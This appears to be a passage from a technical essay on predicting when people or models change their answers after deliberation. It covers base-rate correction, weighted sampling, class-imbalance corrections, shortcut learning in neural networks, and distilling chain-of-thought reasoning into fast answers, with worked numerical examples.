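If a natural collection has 100 changed answers and 900 unchanged ones, a developer can balance it by keeping all the changed answers and a random ninth of the unchanged ones. When a model that is well calibrated on the balanced set gives cases a 90% chance of change, nine out of ten of those cases changed. Each unchanged answer in the balanced set represents nine in the original collection, so the original collection has nine unchanged answers for every nine changed ones among such cases, and the real proportion that changed is 50%.

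In general, let s be the change rate in the training data and r the rate in use. The correction multiplies the odds, meaning the probability divided by one minus the probability:

corrected odds = stated odds × [r / (1 − r)] / [s / (1 − s)].

With s at 50% and r at 10%, this divides the odds by nine.

| Stated chance of change | Stated odds | Corrected odds | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
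| 70% | 2.33 | 0.26 | 21% |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 50% |
| 99% | 99 | 11 | 92% |

The most accurate verdicts therefore come from reversing a fast judgment only when the uncorrected model's predicted chance of change is above 90%. Most software acts at 50% by default, which corresponds to a real chance of 10%. By the threshold formula given earlier, that is right for someone who thinks an overlooked change is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Developers who train on balanced data are in effect choosing that weighting, often without noticing.

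The correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so it can't improve AUC. It also requires knowing r. The 90% forecast should become 32% if only 5% of answers change in use, and 69% if 20% change. An evaluator who has only an enriched set can't estimate r from it and needs at least a modest random sample.

The kind of rescaling Sicilia and colleagues use can make the same adjustment. They divide the logarithm of the odds by one number and subtract another, fitting both numbers to about 250 examples. Dividing by 1 and subtracting the logarithm of 9 gives the correction above. But if the examples come from an enriched set, the rescaling fits the probabilities to the enriched rate, and they will be wrong again when the predictor is used.

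### Choosing which cases to deliberate on

Tan and colleagues could assemble a balanced test because the forum's users had already deliberated, unpaid, and marked the arguments that changed their minds. A developer who has to pay for deliberation can't select cases this way, because nobody knows which cases involve a change of mind until someone has deliberated. If 10% of deliberations produce a change, finding 500 changes by random sampling takes about 5,000 deliberations.

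Fast judgments take little effort to collect, though, and people's confidence in them partly predicts whether they will change. A developer can therefore first collect a fast judgment and a confidence rating on every case, then have people deliberate on a larger share of the doubtful cases than of the confident ones. Suppose there are 10,000 cases and only 500 can be deliberated on. People were unsure about 2,000 cases and would change their judgment on 30% of them after deliberating. They were confident about the other 8,000 and would change their judgment on 5%. That makes 600 changes among the unsure cases and 400 among the confident ones, or 10% of all cases.

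Sampling in proportion means deliberating on 100 unsure cases and 400 confident ones, which finds 30 + 20 = 50 changes on average. Deliberating on 400 unsure cases and 100 confident ones finds an average of 120 + 5 = 125, but this sample heavily over-represents unsure cases. To describe all 10,000 cases, the evaluator has to weight each sampled case by the number of cases it stands for. The weight is 2,000 / 400 = 5 for an unsure case and 8,000 / 100 = 80 for a confident one.

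The weights can change the result a great deal. Suppose a predictor catches 90 of the 120 unsure changes and one of the five confident ones. Its raw change recall is 91 out of 125, or 73%. The weighted figure is

(90 × 5 + 1 × 80) / (120 × 5 + 5 × 80) = 530 / 1,000 = 53%.

If it had happened to catch two of the five confident changes instead of one, the weighted recall would have been 61%, eight points higher, because each of those cases counts as 80 in the weighting.

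Survey statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the 125 changes, the weights add up to 120 × 5 + 5 × 80 = 1,000, and the squared weights add up to 120 × 25 + 5 × 6,400 = 35,000. The effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 35,000, or about 29. This is smaller than the effective sample size under plain proportional sampling, even though this plan found two and a half times as many changes.

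| Unsure + confident cases | Changes found, on average | Weights | Effective changes | Margin of error on a recall of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 400 | 30 + 20 | 20 and 20 | 50 | ±14 points |
| 400 + 100 | 120 + 5 | 5 and 80 | 29 | ±18 points |
| 190 + 310 | 57 + 15.5 | 10.5 and 25.8 | 60 | ±13 points |

The last row is the best split for estimating overall change recall, assuming that recall is similar in the two groups. It makes the number of deliberations in each group proportional to the group's size times the square root of its change rate. The weights are 2,000 × √0.30 ≈ 1,095 for the unsure cases and 8,000 × √0.05 ≈ 1,789 for the confident ones, or 38% and 62% of the budget. The developer has to guess the two change rates in advance, perhaps from a small pilot, but a rough guess is enough because the effective size changes little near the best split.

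The gain over proportional sampling is disappointing, from 50 effective changes to 60. Confidence is too weak a guide, since 400 of the 1,000 changes are among the confident answers. If the unsure group contained 900 of them, the best split would be 300 unsure answers and 200 confident ones, which would give 100 effective changes, twice as many as proportional sampling. But the test would then include only two or three reversals of confident answers, the changes a developer most needs a predictor to find.

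The best split depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. To measure recall on confident answers, the evaluator should use all 500 deliberations on those answers and expect 25 reversals. To find out only whether a predictor beats copying, the evaluator needs no split and can deliberate only on cases where the predictor departs from the fast judgment, because in all other cases the predictor and the copier give the same answer. The predictor in the earlier example disagreed with the copier in 95 of 1,000 cases, which would be 950 of 10,000. Deliberating on 500 of those would give its change precision to within about three points, and the predictor beats copying if that precision is above one half.

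Developers can't measure recall if they deliberate only on the cases that the predictor flags as likely to change, because the test would leave out every change the predictor missed. Weights can correct for a group of cases that the evaluator sampled lightly, but not if the evaluator skipped the group entirely.

### Should the training data be balanced too?

Many developers also balance their training data so that a model doesn't learn to predict the common outcome every time. They can discard cases from the larger class (undersampling), duplicate cases from the smaller one (oversampling) or create artificial cases between existing ones (SMOTE). Most of the evidence on whether this helps comes from medicine, where the rare outcome is a disease or a death rather than a change of mind.

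van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, conclude that it usually doesn't. They trained logistic regressions on simulated data and on the records of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, of which about 20% were malignant. None of the three methods made the models better at telling the two outcomes apart. On the tumour data, the AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. All three made the estimated risks far too high.

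At the default threshold of 50%, the ordinary models detected only about 30% of the malignant tumours, while the balanced ones detected around 70%. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, the ordinary models did about as well as the balanced ones had, and still gave sound probabilities.

The distortion is about as large as the base-rate correction predicts. When 10% of the simulated cases had the outcome, balancing raised the log-odds by a median of at least 2.1, against a predicted 2.2 (the logarithm of nine). When 1% did, the shift was at least 4.5, against a predicted 4.6. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds removed almost all of this average error. But Van den Goorbergh and colleagues see little point in balancing the data and then correcting the result unless balancing makes the model better at distinguishing cases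 with the outcome from those without it.

Their study covered only logistic regression, so more flexible models might have behaved differently. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of model on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. That is a large increase, since forecasting 10% for every patient when the risk is 10% scores only 0.090. They also cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration didn't fully repair the probabilities of balanced models.

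*Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* gives an example at a rate close to 10%. In one of its datasets, 11.4% of patients had the disease, so predicting 11.4% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.101. A logistic regression scored 0.076 without SMOTE, a skill of about 25% over that flat forecast, and 0.130 with SMOTE, a skill of about −29%.

Some evidence still supports balancing. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a study of deaths after heart surgery, cites Yang and colleagues, who found that a more careful form of oversampling improved the detection of rare deaths. It also cites Welvaars and colleagues, who found that resampling could raise apparent discrimination for some algorithms but that the predicted risks were often too high, and a scoping review, which found that the effects depend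 on context. Neural networks raise further questions because reweighting rare cases can change what they learn during training.

The medical results suggest training a predictor of verdicts on the natural proportions and moving the threshold. A higher threshold would probably have prevented many of the false alarms from the rebuttal model that Gao and colleagues trained on balanced reviews.

This advice applies to cases that people have already deliberated on. Duplicating a change case adds no information about why people change their minds, and undersampling discards cases where people kept their answers, which took just as much work to collect. Spending the next 500 deliberations on cases where a change is more likely, however, adds changes that the model has never seen. The developer must still record how each case was chosen, because nobody can recover the natural change rate from the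 enlarged collection without the sampling weights.

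## Why training favours a shortcut that is usually right

A neural network trained on verdicts in their natural proportions tends to learn to predict the first impression before it learns anything about how reconsideration changes it, and it may never learn the second part. Researchers have studied this kind of failure most closely in image recognition, where they can set how often a shortcut is right and see which cases a network gets wrong.

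### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image set called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A network had to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against forest. The background corresponds to the first impression, and the images where bird and background conflict correspond to change cases. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 have this conflict, and only 56 of those show a waterbird on land.

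The researchers sorted the test images into four groups by bird and background and reported *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where the network did worst. Verdicts can be sorted the same way, by fast judgment and final answer. Worst-group accuracy would then show when a predictor correctly predicts changes from no to yes but misses changes from yes to no. Change recall can hide this difference because it counts both kinds of change together.

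The table compares three ways of training. Reweighting gives more weight to images from rare groups. Worst-group training concentrates on the group with the highest loss, the penalty for errors that training tries to minimise. The first row and the last column are calculations that use the background as the copy baseline.

| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Skill over the background rule |
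|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule alone | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 40% |
| Reweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 2% |
| Worst-group training | 93.5% | 91.4% | −30% |

After ordinary training, the network misclassifies more than a third of the images in its worst group, although its average accuracy looks excellent. Worst-group training mostly fixes this, but the network then makes about 65 errors per 1,000 images, compared with 50 for a rule that uses only the background.

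That trade-off is reasonable if the network must work wherever birds turn up. It is harder to justify for verdicts, because a first impression remains good evidence about the verdict, unlike a pasted background, which has no real connection with the bird. On these figures, the worst-group network makes fewer errors than the background rule when the background conflicts with the bird in more than about 6.5% of images. If 10% conflicted, the network would still make about 65 errors per 1,000 images, compared with 100 for the rule. A predictor of verdicts is unlikely to be that accurate, so conflicts would have to be more common before it did better than relying on first impressions.

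Text has similar shortcuts. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so these words alone are a good clue. A model that relies on them may wrongly label "The shop opens every day of the year" and "The shop never closes for a whole day" a contradiction. After ordinary training, BERT, a language model from 2018, had an average accuracy of 82.8%, but only 66.4% in its worst group. Worst-group training raised accuracy in that group to 77.7%, while reweighting lowered it to 64.8%.

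### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a network learns from 1,000 cases, each containing two clues, a shortcut and a rule. The shortcut gives the right answer in 950 cases and the rule in all 1,000, but the rule's signal is only a fifth as strong, perhaps because the network has to combine many details to use it.

Networks like these usually minimise the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Each case pushes on the network's weights in proportion to its shortfall, which is one minus that probability. Before training, the network gives every answer 50%, so every shortfall is 0.5. For the shortcut, 950 cases push one way and 50 the other, so the net push is 900 × 0.5 = 450. All 1,000 cases push towards the rule, but its signal is only a fifth as strong, so the push is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100. The network therefore learns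 the shortcut first. If the two signals were equally strong, the push towards the rule would be 500, slightly more than the shortcut's 450.

| Stage of training | Average loss | Push towards the rule from the 950 | Push from the 50 | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Network follows the shortcut with 95% confidence | 0.20 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Network has also memorised the 50, with 99% confidence everywhere | 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |

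By the second stage, the shortcut has removed 71% of the loss and can't reduce it further, because more confidence would raise the loss on the 50 exceptions by more than it lowered it on the other 950 cases. The push towards the rule has dropped to a fifth of what it was. This is usually called *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which demonstrated it with photographs of dogs made brighter and of cats made darker. A network that can separate the animals by brightness gets little further push to learn their shapes.

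A weak training signal from the exceptions can still be enough to teach the rule, given time. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) simulates a similar problem with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. When the inputs contained only the clues for the shortcut and the rule, the network learned the shortcut first, then learned the rule from the exceptions. When the inputs also contained random details unique to each case, the network used those details to memorise the exceptions. Its training loss reached zero without the rule, and it followed the shortcut on new cases.

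Medical files contain many irrelevant details. If a doctor changed her mind about a patient who plays the tuba, a large network can fit that case by learning that doctors change their minds about tuba players. This association holds throughout the training data but is useless on new cases.

Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of this result for linear models. If the shortcut is much easier to learn than the rule and the unique details are plentiful, a model that fits all its training data will follow the shortcut on almost every new case, even if the shortcut was right in only slightly more than half of the training cases. Real networks are less extreme. After one pass through the Waterbirds training images, the ordinary network of Sagawa and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly and its worst-group accuracy was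 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The extra training had therefore taught it something about birds.

### Why a larger network can do worse

A network large enough to fit all its training data could learn an imperfect rule for the deliberated verdict, as any such rule will be, and memorise the cases it gets wrong. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that such a network tends towards the solution that leaves fewer cases to memorise. If the best rule it can learn is wrong on 120 of 1,000 verdicts and the first impression is wrong on only 100, the network would tend to use the first impression.

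Wen and colleagues find a similar condition for driving. They argue that an imitator will settle on copying the expert's previous action when the share of moments at which the expert changes action is smaller than the best policy's error on the expert's recordings. Rarer changes or noisier recordings can each cause this, and human verdicts have both problems.

In the 2020 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, giving extra weight to rare groups such as blond men. The smallest network was wrong on 25.6% of its worst group. The largest ones fitted every training photograph and had a lower average error, but were wrong on more than 60% of their worst group. When the researchers balanced the groups in simulated data, or replaced the shortcut with noise, larger networks no longer did worse.

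### Giving the exceptions more weight

Reweighting can remove the imbalance. If each of the 50 exceptions counts 19 times, together they weigh as much as the other 950 cases, so there is no net push towards the shortcut at the start of training. The network then has to learn the rule to improve.

The effect of weighting some examples more heavily can fade as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog". After enough passes through the data, the researchers could not distinguish the results of most weightings from those of unweighted training. The same happened when they trained BERT to recognise paraphrases.

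Byrd and Lipton's explanation starts from theory about simple linear networks. A network that already classifies every training case correctly can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. As it does, the boundary between its two answers settles as far as possible from the nearest cases on each side. That position depends on where the cases lie, not on how much weight each is given in training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a more formal account in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large network parameters restored part of the weighting's effect, but the strength of that penalty then also determines how much the weighting matters, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

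Worst-group training has a similar limit. At each step it raises the weight of the groups with high loss, so unlike fixed weights, its weights change as the network learns. But if the network has memorised the whole training set, no group has a high loss. On the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% accuracy in the worst group with both ordinary and worst-group training. When they stopped after one pass, before the network could memorise the exceptions, worst-group training reached 88.3%.

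Another option is to discard cases from the common groups. For Waterbirds, that means keeping the 56 waterbirds on land and 56 images from each other group, or 224 of the 4,795 images. In the 2020 experiments, a large network trained on such a subset, less than 5% of the data, did about as well as a small network trained on all of it. This seems to conflict with the medical studies, where undersampling didn't help models tell outcomes apart. That may be mainly because those studies mostly tested models with less capacity to memorise, and balanced the outcomes instead of the cases where a shortcut fails. For verdicts, undersampling would still throw away examples that took a lot of deliberation to produce.

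Giving extra weight to changes of mind also gives extra weight to noise, because many of those changes happen by chance. Waterbirds doesn't have this problem, since every waterbird it shows on land really is a waterbird. In the earlier example, reflection explained only a third of the changes, so two-thirds of the extra weight would go to noise. Wen and colleagues warn that their weighting could amplify noisy labels in this way, although they hadn't encountered the problem. They did find that very heavy weights on the moments of change could leave a car unable to stay in its lane.

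### What the network has already learned

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn to recognise birds quite well and still classify them by the background. They trained networks on the Waterbirds dataset with standard training, then tested them on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. It rose from 38.4% to 94% even for a network that had never seen a training image in which bird and background conflicted.

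The fault lay mainly in the last layer, which combines the features found by the earlier layers into an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer, fitted on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, about as high as worst-group training achieves, and on MultiNLI from 65.9% to 74.7%. The new layer is a logistic regression, so it takes minutes to fit.

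This works only if the earlier layers contain what the new layer needs. The Waterbirds networks had first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they probably already had useful bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the true clue much less well in a harder test, where that clue was a picture of a car or a truck and a simple handwritten digit in the same image always matched the right answer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

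The method would also work as a low-compute diagnostic for a verdict predictor. A developer could fit a new last layer on, say, 200 answers that changed on reconsideration and 200 that didn't, then test it on other answers. If it separates the two groups no better than chance, the network's features probably contain little information about reconsideration, and adjusting the weights on those features won't help.

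### When nobody has labelled the exceptions

All these methods need labels showing which training cases are exceptions, or at least a labelled set for tuning. If every case has a fast judgment, a developer can get these labels by comparing it with the deliberated verdict. Otherwise, the developer has to infer them.

Bayat and colleagues use a technique that trains two networks on random halves of the data and has each predict the other's half. A network can't have memorised cases it never saw, so its mistakes there are likely to be exceptions to whatever shortcut it learned. Their own method uses these held-out predictions to shift training towards such cases. With no group labels at any stage, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on the celebrity photographs. It rose less on text, from 67.9% to 73.0% on MultiNLI and from 67.2% to 68.1% on CivilComments,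 a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or harmless.

Held-out mistakes would be a poorer guide for verdicts, since both networks get chance changes of mind wrong. But *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) points out that hand-made labels are expensive and can miss the subtler biases a model has learned. For example, a developer who sorts verdicts by first impression would not notice that a network relies on the length of the file.

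It is uncertain how far this carries over to large language models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses BERT for its tests on text. Today's models are far larger and can easily memorise a few thousand verdicts, which should make the problem worse. But developers often fine-tune them for only a few passes over the data, so the effect of reweighting might not have time to fade. Pretraining on a wide range of text may also have already given them features that bear on why people reconsider.

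### Predicting the change instead of the verdict

If copying the first answer is the shortcut, an obvious idea is to train the network to predict the difference between the two answers. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried this in simulated driving, where the expert's steering and speed controls barely moved in 69% of recorded steps.

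Their system has two parts. The first takes the last few camera frames and learns to predict how the expert's action will differ from the previous one. The second chooses the action using only the current frame and the first part's internal features. Because the first part predicts only the difference, training does little to make it encode the previous action, so the second part has little to copy. In dense traffic, the system completed 52 of 100 test drives on average, compared with 34 for ordinary imitation and 42 for the reweighting method of Wen and colleagues.

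When Chuang and colleagues drove the car with the change predictor alone, adding its output to the previous action, the predictor failed every time. They concluded that its features lacked necessary information about the current scene.

For verdicts, changing the target does nothing to the score by itself. Let f be the probability a person gives at first, v the probability after deliberation, and d the change a model predicts. The squared error of the resulting forecast is

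(f + d − v)² = (d − (v − f))²,

which is also the squared error of the predicted change. A model that predicts d = 0 every time is a copier under another name and gets the copier's score. It is easier to spot, though, since a column of zeros is more conspicuous than a column of plausible verdicts. Any further benefit would have to come from the design, for example by having the network predict the change from the case alone and adding the fast judgment only at the end.

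Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying by replacing the earlier camera frames with repeats of the current one, so that a moving car appeared to be standing still. The ordinary imitator then wrongly stopped in 41% of cases, compared with 23% for the reweighted imitator and 16% for their own method. An evaluator could test a verdict predictor in a similar way by reversing the fast judgment, keeping the case the same, and counting how often the predicted verdict also reverses. Some reversals are legitimate, because a person's first answer is evidence about their last one, but a predictor that reverses on nearly every case is probably ignoring the case.

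### The bird is in the picture

Each Waterbirds image contains the bird, so a network that stops relying on the background can use the bird instead. But Mitt Romney's claim to have cut his state's government doesn't include the state's budget. Someone who looks up the figures may change their mind, but a predictor given only the sentence can't distinguish this claim from a similar one that is accurate, which limits every remedy for the shortcut.

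Suppose people change 100 of 1,000 answers. In 40 of these cases, the reason is visible in the text, perhaps as a contradiction between two paragraphs. In the other 60, the reason is in a source the predictor isn't given, so these cases look just like the 900 where people keep their answer. A perfect learner would identify the 40 but could only assign the same probability of change to the remaining 960, and that probability would depend on the weighting.

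| Weight on each change case | Stated chance of change in the 960 | Changes caught, of 100 | False reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40 | 0 |
| 9 | 37.5% | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 57% | 100 | 900 |

The heavier weights raise the predicted chance equally for all 960 cases, without singling out any of the 60. Above a weight of 15, that chance passes one half and the predictor reverses its answer on all 960. A large network might still memorise the 60 during training, and its training accuracy would then make it look as if it had solved the problem.

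The driving experiments show how much missing information can reduce performance. When Wen and colleagues gave the policy a single camera frame and the car's speed, it completed 42.7% of the test drives. Without the speed, it completed 9.2%. Reweighting a policy that saw several frames brought the completion rate back up to 36.8%, because the speed can be worked out from how the view changes between frames.

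A developer can test whether a verdict predictor lacks the information or failed to learn from it by giving it the facts the people found during their research, such as the budget figures, but not their conclusions. If change recall rises sharply, the predictor could use the facts but didn't have them. It then needs a way to look things up, which means doing some of the deliberation it was supposed to replace.

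## Teaching a fast model the verdicts of a slow one

A language model can deliberate in place of a person by writing out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. This takes seconds or minutes of computing instead of hours of human work, so a developer can collect thousands of these slow answers and count how often they differ from the answers the model gives directly. Researchers have also trained models to give the slow answer without writing out the reasoning. In one set of experiments, this worked very well for judging which of two responses is better but not at all for arithmetic.

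### Two answers from one model

Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, can answer either quickly or after reasoning. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the model normally writes its reasoning in a marked block before it answers. For a quick answer, the software fills in an empty block, and the model responds at once. Both answers come from the same network with the same information, so they can differ only because of the reasoning or by chance. A developer can measure the chance variation by running the quick mode twice. This is a cleaner control than re-asking people, because the model doesn't remember its first answer.

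Models often keep their quick answer after reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports how often models' final answers changed when their written reasoning was removed. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, at most 20% of answers changed, so a predictor that copied the quick answer would have matched at least 80% of the slow ones. The highest rate of change was 52%, for one model on questions about sports.

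The slow answer can also depend on when the reasoning stops. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to answer at successive points in their reasoning. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer briefly changed and then changed back about three times per chain of reasoning.

More reasoning can make an answer worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 cases in which a model solved a competition maths problem under a short limit on reasoning but got it wrong under a longer one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the correct answer. On one counting problem, it correctly reached 220, then double-checked and changed its answer to 198. A fast model trained on the answers from the longer reasoning would learn the wrong answer to this problem.

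### Training on slow answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, trained Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, on its own slow answers. This kind of training is called distillation. They used questions without known answers and proceeded as follows:

1. Run a slow method on each question, then discard everything it wrote except the final answer.
2. Filter the answers for consistency. For some tasks, they ran the method several times and kept the majority answer. For judging, they swapped the order of the two responses and dropped the pair if the winner changed.
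3. Train the same model to give the remaining answers directly.

The slow method varied with the task. The model rephrased the question before joining the last letters of several words or working out which way up a coin was after a series of possible flips. It rewrote quiz questions to remove misleading hints. It judged pairs of responses by listing criteria, scoring the responses on each criterion separately and averaging the scores. For arithmetic word problems, it wrote out the steps.

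| Task | Quick answer | Slow answer | Quick answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Quiz with misleading hints | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging pairs, Open Assistant | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Judging pairs, MT-bench | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% |
| Arithmetic | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The judging rows give agreement with human judges, and the other rows give accuracy. The trained judge agreed with human judges more often than the slow method did, using four tokens (word fragments) per verdict instead of more than 2,000.

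More than half of the improvement on the last-letter task didn't require any slow answers. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own quick answers, filtered in the same way, accuracy still rose from 30% to 69.5%. For coin flips, the same control scored 54.5%, slightly worse than no training, so the slow answers were essential there. The researchers don't report this control for judging or arithmetic.

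A model that is more accurate than its teacher predicts the teacher's answers poorly. The trained model got 98% of the last-letter questions right, and a single run of the slow method got 44.5%. The two could therefore give the same answer at most 46.5% of the time, with both right on 44.5% of the questions and both making the same mistake on 2%. The trained model is excellent for someone who wants correct answers, but it is wrong more than half the time as a predictor of this particular deliberator's verdict, mistakes included, which is what Evans wanted to know about Alice.

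### What the fast judge learned

Much of the judge's improvement came from ignoring the order of the responses. Yu and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders and counted how often its verdict changed.

| Verdict depends on order | Quick judge | Slow judge | Trained quick judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 56.7% | 30.4% | 12.2% |
| MT-bench | 80.9% | 21.1% | 9.1% |

These figures show that the trained judge wasn't copying the original quick judge. On MT-bench, the original's verdict depended on the order in 80.9% of pairs, and the trained judge's in 9.1%. So in at least 71.8% of pairs, the original changed its verdict when the order changed and the trained judge didn't. The two disagreed in at least one of the two orders for each of those pairs, which is at least 36% of all verdicts. By the same argument, the slow judge disagreed with the quick one in at least 30%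 of verdicts. The figures don't measure how many of those changes the trained judge got right.

On Open Assistant, greater consistency may explain the whole gain. If verdicts that change with the order of the responses count as disagreements with the human judge, then on the remaining pairs the quick judge agreed with people about 74% of the time, the slow one 71% and the trained one 67%. This decline needn't mean that the trained judge was worse, since it gave consistent verdicts on more pairs, probably including harder ones. But there is no sign that it otherwise became better at telling good responses from bad ones.

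### A general rule or a fresh calculation

Ignoring the order of two responses is the same correction for every pair, so a model could learn it from all of the nearly 20,000 training pairs. In arithmetic, the steps and the answer change from one question to the next. Suppose a shop sells 14 pens on Monday, twice as many on Tuesday, and 9 fewer on Wednesday than on Tuesday. The total is 14 + 28 + 19 = 61, but a training example with only the question and "61" gives little indication of how to get there.

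Errors in the training answers can't explain the failure. Only 57% of the 7,461 arithmetic answers were correct, but if that had been the main problem, the trained model should have scored well above 7%.

The coin task complicates the explanation because it also needs a calculation for each case, but that calculation is short and always the same. The coin ends up as it started if the number of flips is even. Part of the difficulty was understanding the question. When Yu and colleagues added "Flip means reverse" and an instruction to answer yes or no, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 56% to 67%, about half the gain from the slow method. Success therefore probably depends on how many dependent steps the network must complete before it starts its answer, and on whether those steps are the same from case to case. The researchers leave open when distillation works.

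A developer can get a hint in advance by checking whether the reasoning affects the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained models to solve tasks with and without written reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning did little to produce or support the answer, the two kinds of training led to final accuracies that differed by only about five percentage points on average.

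The arithmetic result also doesn't prove that calculations can't be distilled. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a method in which the teacher sees the full reasoning but the student sees only the later part or none of it. The student learns to do the hidden part internally and can still write out the rest. This is a compromise between answering directly and deliberating in full, and a developer can choose how much of the reasoning to hide.

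### What the consistency filter removes

Filtering improves training by removing unreliable answers. Without it, the last-letter model scored 87.5% instead of 98%. But a slow method is most likely to be inconsistent on hard questions, where the quick and slow answers probably also differ most often.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, deliberation changes 40% of the 200 shaky answers and 2.5% of the 800 firm ones. Suppose the slow method is consistent on half of the shaky cases and 95% of the firm ones, and that within each group, whether it is consistent on a case is unrelated to whether deliberation changes the answer.

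| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cases | 800 | 760 |
| Shaky cases | 200 | 100 |
| Changes | 100 | 59 |
| Change rate | 10% | 6.9% |
| Copy baseline | 90% | 93.1% |

The filter discards 14% of the cases and 41% of the changes. This makes copying the fast judgment more accurate on the training data, and also on the test data if an evaluator filters it the same way. In Yu and colleagues' judging experiment, the filter may have removed about 6,000 of the 19,672 training pairs, if the slow judge was as inconsistent on those as on the test pairs.

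Discarding some of these changes does no harm. If the slow method picks a different response when the order of the two is reversed, its departure from the quick answer may be an accident of the order. But the filter can't separate these accidents from good corrections that the slow method makes only some of the time.

A majority vote can also keep the wrong answer. Suppose the slow method gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote over nine runs is then right only 27% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered the expected accuracy of small language models on most of the hard science problems in its benchmark. Two low-compute methods for deciding when to vote failed to prevent this.

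Even so, agreement can be a better filter than correctness. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) compared the two as ways to choose training pairs for a model that judges responses about images. On two sets of test questions, pairs chosen by majority vote gave results 8.6% and 9.5% better than pairs chosen using the known correct answers. Voting kept more examples, but part of the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers.

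*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) combines a consistency check with a second filter, which drops questions that the student already solves reliably. The second filter removes many cases where copying works and should raise the change rate in the training data. Another option is to keep the inconsistent cases and train on the proportions. If six of ten slow runs prefer the first response, the target would be 60%. A developer can at least report how many of the removed cases had different quick and slow answers, since a machine can produce both answers for every case.

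### Pairs where the worse response looks better

Distilled judges like Yu and colleagues' do much the same job as *reward models*, which score a language model's responses during training in place of human raters. A scalar reward model gives a score directly, while a generative one can write out its reasoning first. A reward model can learn to score appearance, because length and neat formatting can make a response look good.

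*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this. In one example, the correct response states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a flawed one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct response 4.48 and the flawed one 4.47. A longer version of the flawed response scored 4.66.

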